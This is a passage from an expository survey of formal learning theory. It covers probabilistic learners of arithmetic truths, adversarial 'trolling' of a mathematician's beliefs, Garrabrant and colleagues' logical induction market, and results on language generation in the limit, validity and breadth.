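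We can also construct a true statement that a given learner comes to disbelieve. By the recursion theorem, there is a program D that prints a mark at stage n exactly when the learner's probability at that stage for the statement "D prints infinitely many marks" is below 0.01. This statement contradicts "D prints no marks after stage k", which is Π1 for each k.

If D printed only finitely many marks, the Π1 statement would be true for some k and its probability would converge to 1. The probability of "D prints infinitely many marks" would then converge to 0, so D would print a mark at every late stage. This contradicts the assumption, so D prints infinitely many marks. But D prints a mark only when the learner's probability for "D prints infinitely many marks" is below 0.01, so the limit of that probability is at most 0.01. This sentence about D need not be long, since it only has to describe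 the learner's program and the number 0.01, which fits the abstract's remark about short statements.

This learner violates Gaifman's condition. For each k, a finite computation shows that D prints a mark after stage k, and a learner that accepts finished computations will become certain of this. It will therefore become certain of every instance of a generalisation, yet give the generalisation itself a probability of 1% or less. The probabilities proposed in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* satisfy the condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result as showing that these probabilities have no computable approximation.

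### Full coherence makes the learner impossible

A learner can satisfy the three assumptions by believing each Π1 statement until it finds a counterexample and giving probability 0 to every statement that begins with "for every n there is an m". These probabilities are incoherent, because some of the statements given probability 0 follow from Π1 statements that the learner comes to believe.

If we also require a statement's limiting probability to be at least as high as that of any statement that entails it, no learner meets all the requirements. To see this, let E be a program that prints a 0 or a 1 at every stage, and let s be the statement "E prints infinitely many 1s". At each stage, E computes the learner's current probability for s. It prints 1 if that probability is below ⅓ and 0 if it is above ⅔. Otherwise it repeats its previous digit, or prints 0 if there is none.

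The learner's probability for s converges, so it cannot keep moving between values below ⅓ and values above ⅔. E therefore prints the same digit from some stage N on. Suppose that digit is 1. Then "E prints only 1s from stage N on" is a true Π1 statement, so its probability converges to 1. It entails s, so the probability of s also converges to 1 and E must print 0s, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that the digit is 0. Then "E prints only 0s from stage N on" is a true Π1 statement that contradicts s, so the probability of s converges to 0 and E must print 1s, which is again a contradiction.

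Coherence therefore restricts programs that reason about arithmetic, even if we require it only in the limit. A simple program converges to the truth about every Π1 statement, but no program can do this if its probabilities for all statements must also converge to coherent values.

### Swinging a mathematician's opinion

A program can be propositionally coherent at every stage. Suppose it has a computable, propositionally coherent prior and conditions on each theorem when someone proves it. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary who chooses the order of the theorems can keep the program's probability for an unproved statement from converging, without saying anything false. The following version of the argument is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

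Let x be the twin prime conjecture, and suppose the learner gives it a probability of 0.8. The adversary finds a theorem t that the learner doesn't yet know and considers at most 50% likely if x is true. He then announces "if x, then t", which is also a theorem because t is one. The learner conditions on it by ruling out the case in which x is true and t is false. The table shows the result when t has a probability of exactly 0.5 given x.

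| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| x and not t | 0.4 | 0 |
| not x | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The odds on x have fallen from 4:1 to 2:1. Four more announcements of the same kind, each with a new theorem, reduce them to 1:8, a probability of 11%. To raise the probability again, the adversary finds theorems t that the learner considers 50% likely if x is false, and announces "if not x, then t" for each one. Six of these announcements bring the odds to 8:1, or 89%, and the adversary can then lower it again.

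Suitable theorems always exist because the theorems and the disprovable statements are inseparable. If the learner gave every theorem a probability above ½ on the assumption that x is true, it would give every disprovable statement a probability below ½, since the negation of such a statement is a theorem. A program could then separate the two sets by computing these probabilities. (If the program can only approximate them, using 0.6 instead of ½ avoids the problem of ties, as in Putnam's argument.) The adversary can find a suitable theorem by listing all theorems and computing the learner's probability for each one.

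The learner's new probabilities are again computable and propositionally coherent, so the adversary can repeat the trick. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove x, and the learner gives positive probability to every statement that they do not disprove, the adversary can keep the probability of x swinging forever. Even for statements that mathematicians will eventually settle, the swings can leave the learner almost certain of the wrong answer just before seeing the proof.

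The adversary succeeds by telling the learner less than he knows. Suppose the learner in the table also considers t 50% likely if x is false. If the adversary then announced t itself, only the cases "x and t" and "not x and t" would remain, with initial probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the learner's probability for x would return to 80%. But the learner may not converge even if the adversary eventually reveals every theorem. Demski proves this for learners that condition on the fact that t has a proof, rather than on t. The adversary can insert extra theorems into any sequence of theorems so that the probabilities of some statements never settle.

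Real mathematicians also lower their confidence in a claim when they discover unwelcome consequences. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which we can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably doubt the axiom. Demski worries less about malicious informants than about learners who mislead themselves by the order in which they happen to look for proofs.

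### Eisenstat's reply

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that no adversary can manipulate in this way. Eisenstat gives every statement a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. He then imagines drawing an endless series of statements at random according to these weights, discarding any that is inconsistent in propositional logic with those already kept. The prior probability of a statement is the chance that it is ever drawn and kept.

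*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a similar prior that Demski had proposed in 2012. Demski's prior discards every statement that contradicts the earlier ones by full logic, including the rules for "for every" and "there is". No program can always detect such contradictions, so a program can compute this prior only in the limit. A program can compute Eisenstat's prior to any accuracy because, for any given statement, there is a time by which either it or its negation has almost certainly been drawn, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains.

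Eisenstat's learner, like the one in Garrabrant's argument, has a computable, propositionally coherent prior and learns by conditioning. When the adversary announces "if x, then t", the learner in Garrabrant's argument conditions on the truth of that statement, whereas Eisenstat's conditions on the fact that it was the next statement announced, which is a claim about the informant as well as about mathematics.

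Suppose x and its negation each have a weight of 0.02. As long as the adversary's announcements leave both possible, each has a chance of at least 0.02 of coming next, so the probability of x stays between 0.02 and 0.98.

The probability of x also converges, which these bounds alone don't guarantee, since they would allow it to swing between 11% and 89% forever. To see why it converges, we choose a finite set of statements that includes x and its negation and has a total weight of at least 0.999. At each draw, x is at least 20 times as likely to be drawn as all the statements outside the set combined. So the chance that nature announces one of those before it settles x is at most 1/21, or less than 5%.

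The set is finite, so its statements have only finitely many combinations of truth values, and after some point the announcements rule out no more of them. Later announcements can then affect x only through statements outside the set, so they can move the probability of x by less than 5 percentage points. We can make this figure as small as we like by choosing a larger set. The same argument shows that the limit depends only on which statements the adversary eventually announces, not on their order.

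If he eventually announces every theorem, the limiting probabilities are coherent with the Peano axioms. By the argument about program E, this learner cannot converge to 1 on every true Π1 statement. It can fail on those that the axioms cannot prove, and Kurt Gödel proved that such statements exist if the axioms are consistent. The negation of such a statement never contradicts the announced theorems, so if the negation has a weight of 0.001, the learner's confidence in the true statement will never exceed 0.999.

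In the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, one reader objects that the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many statements can have a weight above any given threshold. For example, at most 100 statements can have weights of 0.01 or more. For all the others, the bounds allow swings from below 1% to above 99%. Each statement's probability will swing this far only finitely often, but the learner cannot know when the swings are over.

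Another commenter calls the escape "a bit cheaty", because the learner assumes that statements come from a fixed distribution. After a million announcements chosen to discredit x, the learner still expects the next one to be a random draw. Eisenstat's prior therefore limits the damage an adversary can do but does not let the learner recognise one.

### Choosing a premise to give up

The assumption that a learner should condition only on the truth of what it hears helps make it easy to manipulate, and is the easiest such assumption to give up. An ornithologist who knows that somebody is showing her only the white ravens should not conclude that most ravens are white, and a learner who knows that somebody is selecting the theorems it sees should likewise account for the selection. Doing so requires a model of the informant, and a wrong model can also mislead the learner. Demski also sees a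 conflict with another ideal, because he suspects that a learner that revises its mathematical opinions in any way other than conditioning on proofs would, by its own standards, want to change its method.

No program can achieve coherence with all theorems at finite stages, either. Propositional coherence is a very weak replacement, since a learner can satisfy it and still give different probabilities to "for every x, x = x" and "for every y, y = y". Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a requirement between the two, for instance that a learner who has learned A and "if A, then B" be certain of B. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note about earlier proposals of this kind, such a rule does not determine what probabilities to assign before anyone has found the proof.

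It is harder to choose which assumption of the argument about program E to give up, because each looks reasonable. An uncomputable learner could believe all and only the arithmetical truths, but nobody could use it. A program that lets some of its probabilities fluctuate forever can still converge on every Π1 statement, but its probabilities for some Π2 statements will never settle. Eisenstat's learner never becomes certain of some true Π1 statements, and neither do the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues, whose probabilities also become coherent in the limit. This is a loss for someone who wants the truth, because the simple program that waits for a counterexample converges on all of them.

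That program can also assign probabilities to Π1 and Π2 statements that are not coherent with each other. The betting argument gives little reason to require this coherence. A counterexample settles a bet on a Π1 statement, but no finite number of checked cases can settle a bet on whether a program prints infinitely many marks. Only a proof could, and for some of these statements there is none. The accuracy argument is stronger because it does not depend on settling bets. But it compares probabilities held at a single moment, and doesn't show that a program could compute the better ones at every stage while still converging on Π1 statements.

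## Requiring coherence only in the limit

Only a learner who sees every logical consequence can fully meet the standard set by the betting argument. Hacking (1967) and Eells (1990) therefore called for weaker versions of the argument. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, builds on this idea. It allows a learner with limited computing power to be incoherent at every stage, as long as no efficient betting strategy can profit from the incoherence forever and the incoherence disappears in the limit.

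Coherence in the limit is too weak by itself. A learner can satisfy it while assigning a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, and probability 1 afterwards. If the theorem states the output of a long computation, the learner's probabilities for the possible outputs may be unreasonable until it finishes the computation.

### Two partial solutions

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first solved two parts of this problem separately. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, worked on logical patterns. Their condition, later renamed *inductive coherence*, concerns lists of statements that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long the proofs may be. It has three parts:

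1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
2. If each statement on a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement at stage n converges.
3. Take three lists such that, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth statements is true. The probabilities of these statements at stage n then add up to 1 in the limit.

Suppose the first list contains only theorems and the other two only repeat a contradiction. The contradictions' probabilities go to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem at stage n must go to 1, even if finding its shortest proof would take far longer. A list may also repeat a single statement forever, so inductive coherence implies ordinary coherence in the limit.

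In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied statistical patterns. Their learner predicts the results of large computations from those of smaller ones, and may wait arbitrarily long to find out whether a prediction was right. An example from *Logical Induction* shows why average scores can then mislead. Questions come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the questions in a group have the same unpredictable answer. The right forecast for each question is 50%, but a forecaster who always says "yes" has a better average score whenever the latest group's answer is "yes". Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore judge forecasters on widely spaced questions. Their algorithm converges to the best possible predictions, but they can give only "very weak bounds" on how long this takes.

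In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, MIRI reported that the methods for one subproblem did not seem to help with the other, and asked for a single algorithm that could handle both. *Logical Induction* presented one later that year.

### Prices and traders

In *Logical Induction*, each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The learner's probabilities on day n are the prices at which it will buy or sell any number of these shares. A *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds theorems to a list over time.

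A *trader* is a program that issues an order for each day, for instance to buy three shares of one statement and sell two of another. It must produce its order for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer each day. The order may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. Without this rule, a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

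Many statements will never have a proof or a disproof, so we cannot wait for every bet to pay out. We instead value a trader's holdings in each *plausible world*, an assignment of truth values that obeys propositional logic and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its worth, over time and across plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a learner whose prices no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise this as a ban on unbounded profits from "finite risk tolerance".

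### An example with two prices

Let A be the twin prime conjecture and B the statement that there are twin primes with more than a trillion digits. A implies B, but suppose a share of A costs 60 cents and a share of B costs 50. A trader who sells one share of A and buys one of B takes in 10 cents immediately.

| World | Owed on A | Received on B | Total, with the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $1 | $1 | +$0.10 |
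| A false, B true | $0 | $1 | +$1.10 |
| A and B both false | $0 | $0 | +$0.10 |
| A true, B false | $1 | $0 | −$0.90 |

Once the deductive process lists "if A, then B", the last world is no longer plausible, and the trader gains at least 10 cents whatever the truth about twin primes. De Finetti would already call these prices irrational. A logical inductor may make this mistake on a thousand days, but not forever, because a trader that repeated the trade every day would gain without limit and risk nothing.

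To see how a program can set better prices, suppose this is the only trader and the size of its order equals the price gap. With A at 60 cents and B at 50 cents, it orders a sale of 0.1 shares of A and a purchase of 0.1 shares of B. The program then lowers a price by $1 for each share in a sell order and raises it by $1 for each share in a buy order, keeping prices between $0 and $1. The new prices are 50 cents for A and 60 cents for B, and at these prices the trader places no order.

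With more complicated orders, repeating this adjustment might never settle the prices. But the adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are always some prices that it leaves unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. Since the exact prices may be irrational, the program tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the order on day n could gain at most $2⁻ⁿ. Over all days, the trader then gains less than $1.

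### One firm for all traders

The algorithm has to defeat every efficient trader at once. It does so by combining them into a single trading firm:

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader k joins the firm on day k.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
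3. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds up the results.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's combined order gains at most $2⁻ⁿ in any world. These are the learner's probabilities for day n.

The weights ensure that the copies together can never lose more than $2. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, and the other copies could not lose enough to cancel its gains. The firm would then gain without limit, which is impossible because its total gain stays below $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

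This proof also limits how often the prices of A and B are in the wrong order. If the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, the weighted gains of any one copy stay below $3. Suppose our trader has a weight of 1/1,024, sells one share of A and buys one of B whenever A costs at least 10 cents more than B, and trades proportionally less at smaller gaps. It can gain at most $3,072, so after the implication appears on the list, there can be at most 30,720 days with a gap of 10 cents or more. The number of days is also limited for every smaller gap, so in the long run A cannot cost more than B.

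### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low, sell it when it was high, and gain at least 20 cents on every round. So an adversary who chooses the order of the theorems, as in Demski's argument, can't keep a price swinging forever, provided that a program could generate his announcements. A logical inductor avoids this swinging because it doesn't condition a fixed prior on each theorem, as a Bayesian would.

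A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent with the axioms. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for a certain gain of 5 cents each. Similar trades bring the price of every disprovable statement to 0 and make the prices of mutually exclusive statements add up correctly. There is also a program for Demski's 2012 prior whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, so the main advantage of logical inductors is what they learn before proofs are found.

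Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. They can prove it for any particular input by running the program, which may take longer than the age of the universe. A trader can write down "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" almost immediately. It buys a share of one of these statements when the price is below 90 cents, waits for the proof, collects at least 10 cents of profit, and repeats. It never has more than $1 at risk, so if the nth statement were this cheap on day n infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach $1. The trader's strategy doesn't depend on why the pattern holds. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

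The same learner satisfies the requirement of inductive coherence. Suppose a program can generate endless groups of seven statements, exactly three of which must be true. The seven prices in each group come to add up to about $3 long before anyone knows which three are true. The learner also learns frequencies. If no efficient method that uses the prices can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents until the learner can work out the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove theorems about the learner's beliefs about its own prices.

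The learner can still be incoherent on a particular day. On day 17, it might give "x and y" a probability of 0.12 and y alone 0.01, which would make the probability of x given y 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 100%, and prove that conditioning all the probabilities on an additional axiom in this way produces another logical inductor.

Conditioning also lets the learner reason about ravens. We can add symbols to the language for "the first raven is black", "the second raven is black" and so on, with no axioms constraining them. The limiting prices then give every finite run of colours at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's universal prior gives it, so they give positive probability to every computable stream. This doesn't contradict Putnam's theorem, because no program can compute the limiting prices.

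### Truths that never reach certainty

If the axioms do not disprove a statement, its price cannot converge to $0. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with $1 to spend. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to $0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for less than $1 in total. There would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. A statement's price also cannot converge to $1 unless the axioms prove it, by the same argument applied to its negation.

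"The Peano axioms are consistent" is a Π1 statement, because it says that for every n, no proof with n symbols ends in a contradiction. If it is true, then by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove it, so its limiting probability is below 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the learner assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1. The learner thus comes to accept every instance of the generalisation but never becomes certain of the generalisation itself, which violates Gaifman's condition.

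This happens because the criterion values shares in every world that no theorem has yet ruled out. If the axioms are consistent, someone who bets that they are inconsistent will never collect, but no theorem will ever rule out the worlds in which she wins, so her shares keep their value there. We could value shares only in worlds where all true Π1 statements hold, but no program can list those statements. And by the argument about program E in the previous section, no computable prices can combine a coherent limit with certainty about every true Π1 statement.

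The limiting probability of an unprovable statement is at most 1 − C·2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the statement's negation, counting only the part of the program that the machine needs to read. This bound guarantees more doubt about a statement when its negation is simpler.

A program that accepts every Π1 statement until it finds a counterexample does better than a logical inductor on the consistency of the axioms, since it is right from the start. It does worse on inconsistent theories with no short proof of a contradiction, because it accepts each one as consistent until it finds the contradiction. If an efficient program generates a list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if the contradiction would take far longer to find. This is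 a reason to accept permanent doubt about some truths if one wants good opinions before a proof is available, but not if one only wants to be right in the end about each Π1 statement.

### Speed and cost

A logical inductor's prices can be completely wrong on any finite number of days. If we set all its prices on the 23rd day to 0, for example, it is still a logical inductor. So knowing that a learner is a logical inductor doesn't tell us whether its prices today are sensible. Salmon raised the same difficulty for convergence to the truth.

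No program can even calculate how long we would have to wait. Suppose a program could name, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever too low after the named day. If the statement is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so we eventually find a price that is too low.

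This proof applies to any computable prices that converge to $1 on the theorems and to less on everything else, so it applies equally to a learner that assigns each statement probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues can fairly reply that no cleverer algorithm would remove this obstacle.

The algorithm's inefficiency is harder to excuse. It searches for prices by brute force, going through lists of fractions and checking each list against every combination of truth values for the statements involved. Ten statements already have more than a thousand combinations. The limits on repeated mistakes are also weak. If the trader that corrects A and B is number 100 on the list of traders, even its copy with a $1 budget has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰¹. The limit on days with a 10-cent gap is then about 8 × 10³¹, compared with about 5 × 10¹² days since the Big Bang.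 The real number of such days could be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no way to determine which questions deserve more computation. They defend the criterion separately from the algorithm, because so many desirable properties follow from a single condition about betting, much as the laws of probability follow from de Finetti's. The criterion can also be adjusted. For example, if we allow traders only n² steps on day n, the resulting learner can run faster but will miss some patterns. *Logical Induction* does not establish how much accuracy a learner would lose for a given saving in time.

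More recently, Mercier and colleagues judge such proposals by two demands from Putnam: an inductive logic should cover a language rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. A logical inductor needs two kinds of prices to meet both demands. A program can compute each day's prices, which may be incoherent, but not the coherent prices they converge to. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem about programs that cooperate with each other only after finding a suitable proof. Such a program distinguishes only between statements it has proved within its budget and all others. Prices would give it degrees of confidence in the unproved statements, but the theorems on logical induction do not guarantee that those prices will be accurate in time if the program must act by a deadline.

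## Generating language in the limit: valid output against full coverage

The learners so far have had to settle on a hypothesis, a program or a set of probabilities. A learner could instead aim only to produce new examples of what it is learning, just as a child can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proposed this as an abstract model of what large language models do. These programs are trained on a large body of text and then produce new text.

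As in Gold's setting, an adversary picks a language K from a known list and shows the learner every string in K, one at a time and in any order. After each string, the learner produces a string of its own, but gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the data. Every language on the list is infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. The learner can check whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list.

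Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a program can generate in the limit for every countable list of languages. For many of these lists, Gold's theorem implies that no learner can identify K. Suppose, for example, that the languages are arithmetic progressions of whole numbers. Some start at a first member and increase forever, and others are endless in both directions. No learner can identify K, because a learner can never tell from the numbers seen so far whether the progression has a first member. But a learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely produce 11, since every progression on the list that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11.

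On other lists, no unseen string belongs to every language that fits the data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of arithmetic progressions with any finite set of extra numbers added. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers so far and adding their difference to the larger one. Eventually, all the extra numbers will have appeared and the two largest will both belong to the progression.

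### A generator that keeps moving to smaller languages

Learning by enumeration fails at this task. If the first language on the list is the set of all whole numbers and K is the set of even numbers, no example will contradict the first language. The learner will stay with it and may produce odd numbers forever. Its conjecture is data-consistent at every stage but too large.

At step t, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner considers only the first t languages on the list and drops those that lack a string it has seen. A remaining language is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining language before it. The learner produces a new string from the last critical language. The table shows this process for a list of the positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on, where K is the multiples of 4. In this example, the learner always produces the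 smallest unseen number in the last critical language.

| Step | Seen so far | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 8, 24 | Even numbers | 2 | No |
| 3 | 8, 24, 16 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 8, 24, 16, 32 | Multiples of 8 | 40 | Yes |
| 5 | 8, 24, 16, 32, 4 | Multiples of 4 | 12 | Yes |

At step 4 the learner moves past K to a smaller language, but its output is still valid because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4.

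To see why this always works, suppose K is the zth language on the list. Each earlier language either contains all of K or lacks some string of K, and the learner drops it when that string appears. After finitely many steps, all the remaining earlier languages contain K, so K is critical and stays critical. Once this has happened and t is at least z, the last critical language is either K or a later one, which must be a subset of K. Everything the learner produces from then on is therefore valid, although the learner can't tell when it has reached this point.

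Finding the critical languages requires knowing whether one language contains another, which no program can determine in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program therefore compares the languages only on the first m strings, and raises m until the last language that passes the test has a new string among those m. K still passes, so from some point on this string belongs to K.

The theorem does not extend to all uncountable families. If K can be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can avoid ever showing a number that the learner has already produced, so the learner never produces a valid new one. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) determines which families, countable or uncountable, allow generation, and proves that a learner can succeed on all of them even if it ignores the order and repetition of its examples.

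When the list of candidate languages is finite, the learner can produce valid strings forever after seeing a number of examples fixed in advance. No fixed number is enough to identify the language, even with only two candidates. For example, if one candidate contains all strings and the other contains all strings of even length, both remain possible after any number of even-length examples.

### Coverage and Angluin's condition

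A generator can stay valid while producing only a small part of the language. Let N be the set of positive whole numbers, and let Qₙ contain the numbers from 1 to n and all the square numbers, so Q₅ is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 16, 25, …}. Suppose K is N, the list is N, Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, and so on, and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, … in order. From step 2 onwards, the last critical language contains only the numbers already seen and the squares, so the generator produces only squares. Squares make up 1% of the first 10,000 numbers, and their share approaches zero as the range grows.

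Researchers compare this narrowing to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the range it should cover, and invalid strings to *hallucinations*, a language model's plausible but false statements. Either problem is easy to avoid if the other is allowed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops producing invalid strings, and a generator that produces every possible string covers the whole language.

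To study both aims together, we let the generator output a set of strings at each step. Whether it can be both valid and complete depends on a condition that Dana Angluin published in 1980. A list satisfies *Angluin's condition* if every language L on it has a finite subset T, called a *tell-tale*, such that no language on the list that contains T is a proper subset of L. Once a learner has seen the tell-tale of L, it can conjecture L without risking that the true language is a proper subset of L. Angluin proved that an ideal learner can identify every language on a list exactly when the list satisfies this condition.

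In the earlier list, {4} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 4, because any language on the list that contains 4 contains every multiple of 4. In the list with the squares, N has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is contained in some Qₙ.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) first proved that validity and full coverage together require identifiability for generators whose possible outputs a program can determine. These include generators that build a text one piece at a time, as language models do. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) identified a particular list on which every generator fails. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas then addressed all generators and all countable lists in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). Their results concern four definitions of coverage,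 or *breadth*.

| Kind of breadth | What the generator's set must be from some point on | Condition on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All the unseen strings of K and nothing else | Angluin's condition |
| Unambiguous | Closer to K than to any other language on the list, counting the strings on which they differ | Angluin's condition |
| Approximate | Only strings of K, with at most finitely many missing | Weak condition |
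| Exhaustive | All of K when combined with the data and earlier outputs, with at most finitely many invalid strings | Weak condition |

The *weak condition* allows a language on the list to contain the tell-tale of L and be a proper subset of L if it lacks only finitely many strings of L. For example, suppose the list contains N and every set formed by removing one number from N. N has no tell-tale, but the list satisfies the weak condition. A generator can achieve approximate breadth by producing every unseen number except the smallest. If K lacks 7, then 7 eventually becomes and remains the smallest unseen number, and from then on the generator's set is exactly right. If K is N, the generator misses only one number at a time.

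In the second case, the missing number keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this instability is unavoidable, because all four kinds of breadth require Angluin's full condition if the generator's set must eventually stop changing (apart from leaving out strings it has seen). Even the weak condition fails for the regular languages, one of the simplest families that computer scientists study.

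### Why no generator can have both

The list with the squares shows why exact breadth fails without tell-tales. Suppose some generator achieved exact breadth for N and for every Qₙ. We show the generator members of Q₂ until its set is exactly the unseen part of Q₂, which must happen because K could be Q₂. We then show the smallest number not yet shown. Let n be the largest number shown so far, so that Qₙ contains all the data. We show members of Qₙ until the generator's set is exactly the unseen part of Qₙ, then again show the smallest number not yet shown, and repeat forever.

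Every whole number eventually appears, so this is a possible stream for N. But the generator's set infinitely often contains only squares and finitely many other numbers, so the generator never settles on covering N. The same stream rules out approximate breadth, because each of those sets misses infinitely many members of N.

For any other list that violates Angluin's condition, we replace N with a language that has no tell-tale, so whatever finite data we have shown, some smaller language on the list contains them. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the argument works for any goal that a generator cannot achieve for two languages at once. So it also rules out generators guaranteed to eventually score strictly better on K than on every other language on the list, on any measure.

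Negative examples remove this obstacle, as they did for Gold's theorem. If every possible string eventually appears, labeled as in K or not in K, learning by enumeration identifies K on every countable list. A generator can then produce all the unseen strings of K.

### Recovering part of the language

A generator given only positive examples can still cover a guaranteed share of K. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) return to learners that produce one string per step and measure how much of K such a learner covers. Let p(m) be the share of the first m strings of K, in some fixed order, that the learner ever produces. The *upper density* is the limit superior of p(m), the highest level that p(m) keeps returning to or approaching as m grows. The *lower density* is the limit inferior, the lowest such level.

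Kleinberg and Wei construct a learner that generates in the limit on every countable list and whose output always has a lower density of at least 1/8. No learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K from the start, because the adversary can always show the first string that neither side has used. Kleinberg and Wei can also guarantee any upper density below 1/2.

On the list with the squares, a learner can achieve positive density by taking occasional risks. It keeps track of M, the largest non-square in the data. All numbers up to M must belong to K, so the learner produces the smallest unused one. If none are left, it usually produces an unused square, but if the latest example has just raised M, it takes a risk and produces the smallest unused number above M. If K is some Qₙ, M can rise only finitely often, so the learner takes finitely many risks. If K is N, M keeps rising,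 and apart from squares the learner uses at least one new number for every two that the adversary uses first. It therefore produces at least a third of N in the long run.

General lists are harder because a language like N, which smaller languages approach step by step, can itself be a step towards a larger language, and this can continue through many levels. Kleinberg and Wei use topology to keep track of these levels. They also study learners that name a language at each step and must eventually name only subsets of K. Such a learner can name K infinitely often, but on some lists it must also infinitely often name subsets whose density is close to 0. The list with the squares is one of these, by the adversary argument above. The strings a learner produces can therefore cover a substantial part of K even if its conjectures keep alternating between all of K and a tiny part of it.

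Density depends on the order in which we list the strings. If we reorder the whole numbers so that every second one is a square, the density of a generator that produces only squares rises from 0 to 1/2. Density also doesn't show which strings are missing, so a generator that covers an eighth of a language might never produce a question.

Later work refines both the measure and the goal. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives tight bounds on the achievable density and considers adversaries that show only part of K, and *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives simpler algorithms. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) uses Banach density, which measures coverage over long stretches anywhere in the order, not only those that start at the beginning. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026)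 lets invalid output continue forever and sets targets for the share of output that is valid and the share of the language that the output covers.

### Detecting invalid output

We could also leave the generator unchanged and try to detect whether it ever produces invalid strings. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) represents a language model by the fixed set G of strings it can produce. A detector receives positive examples of K and can check whether any given string belongs to G. It succeeds if it settles on the right answer to whether every string in G is valid, i.e. belongs to K.

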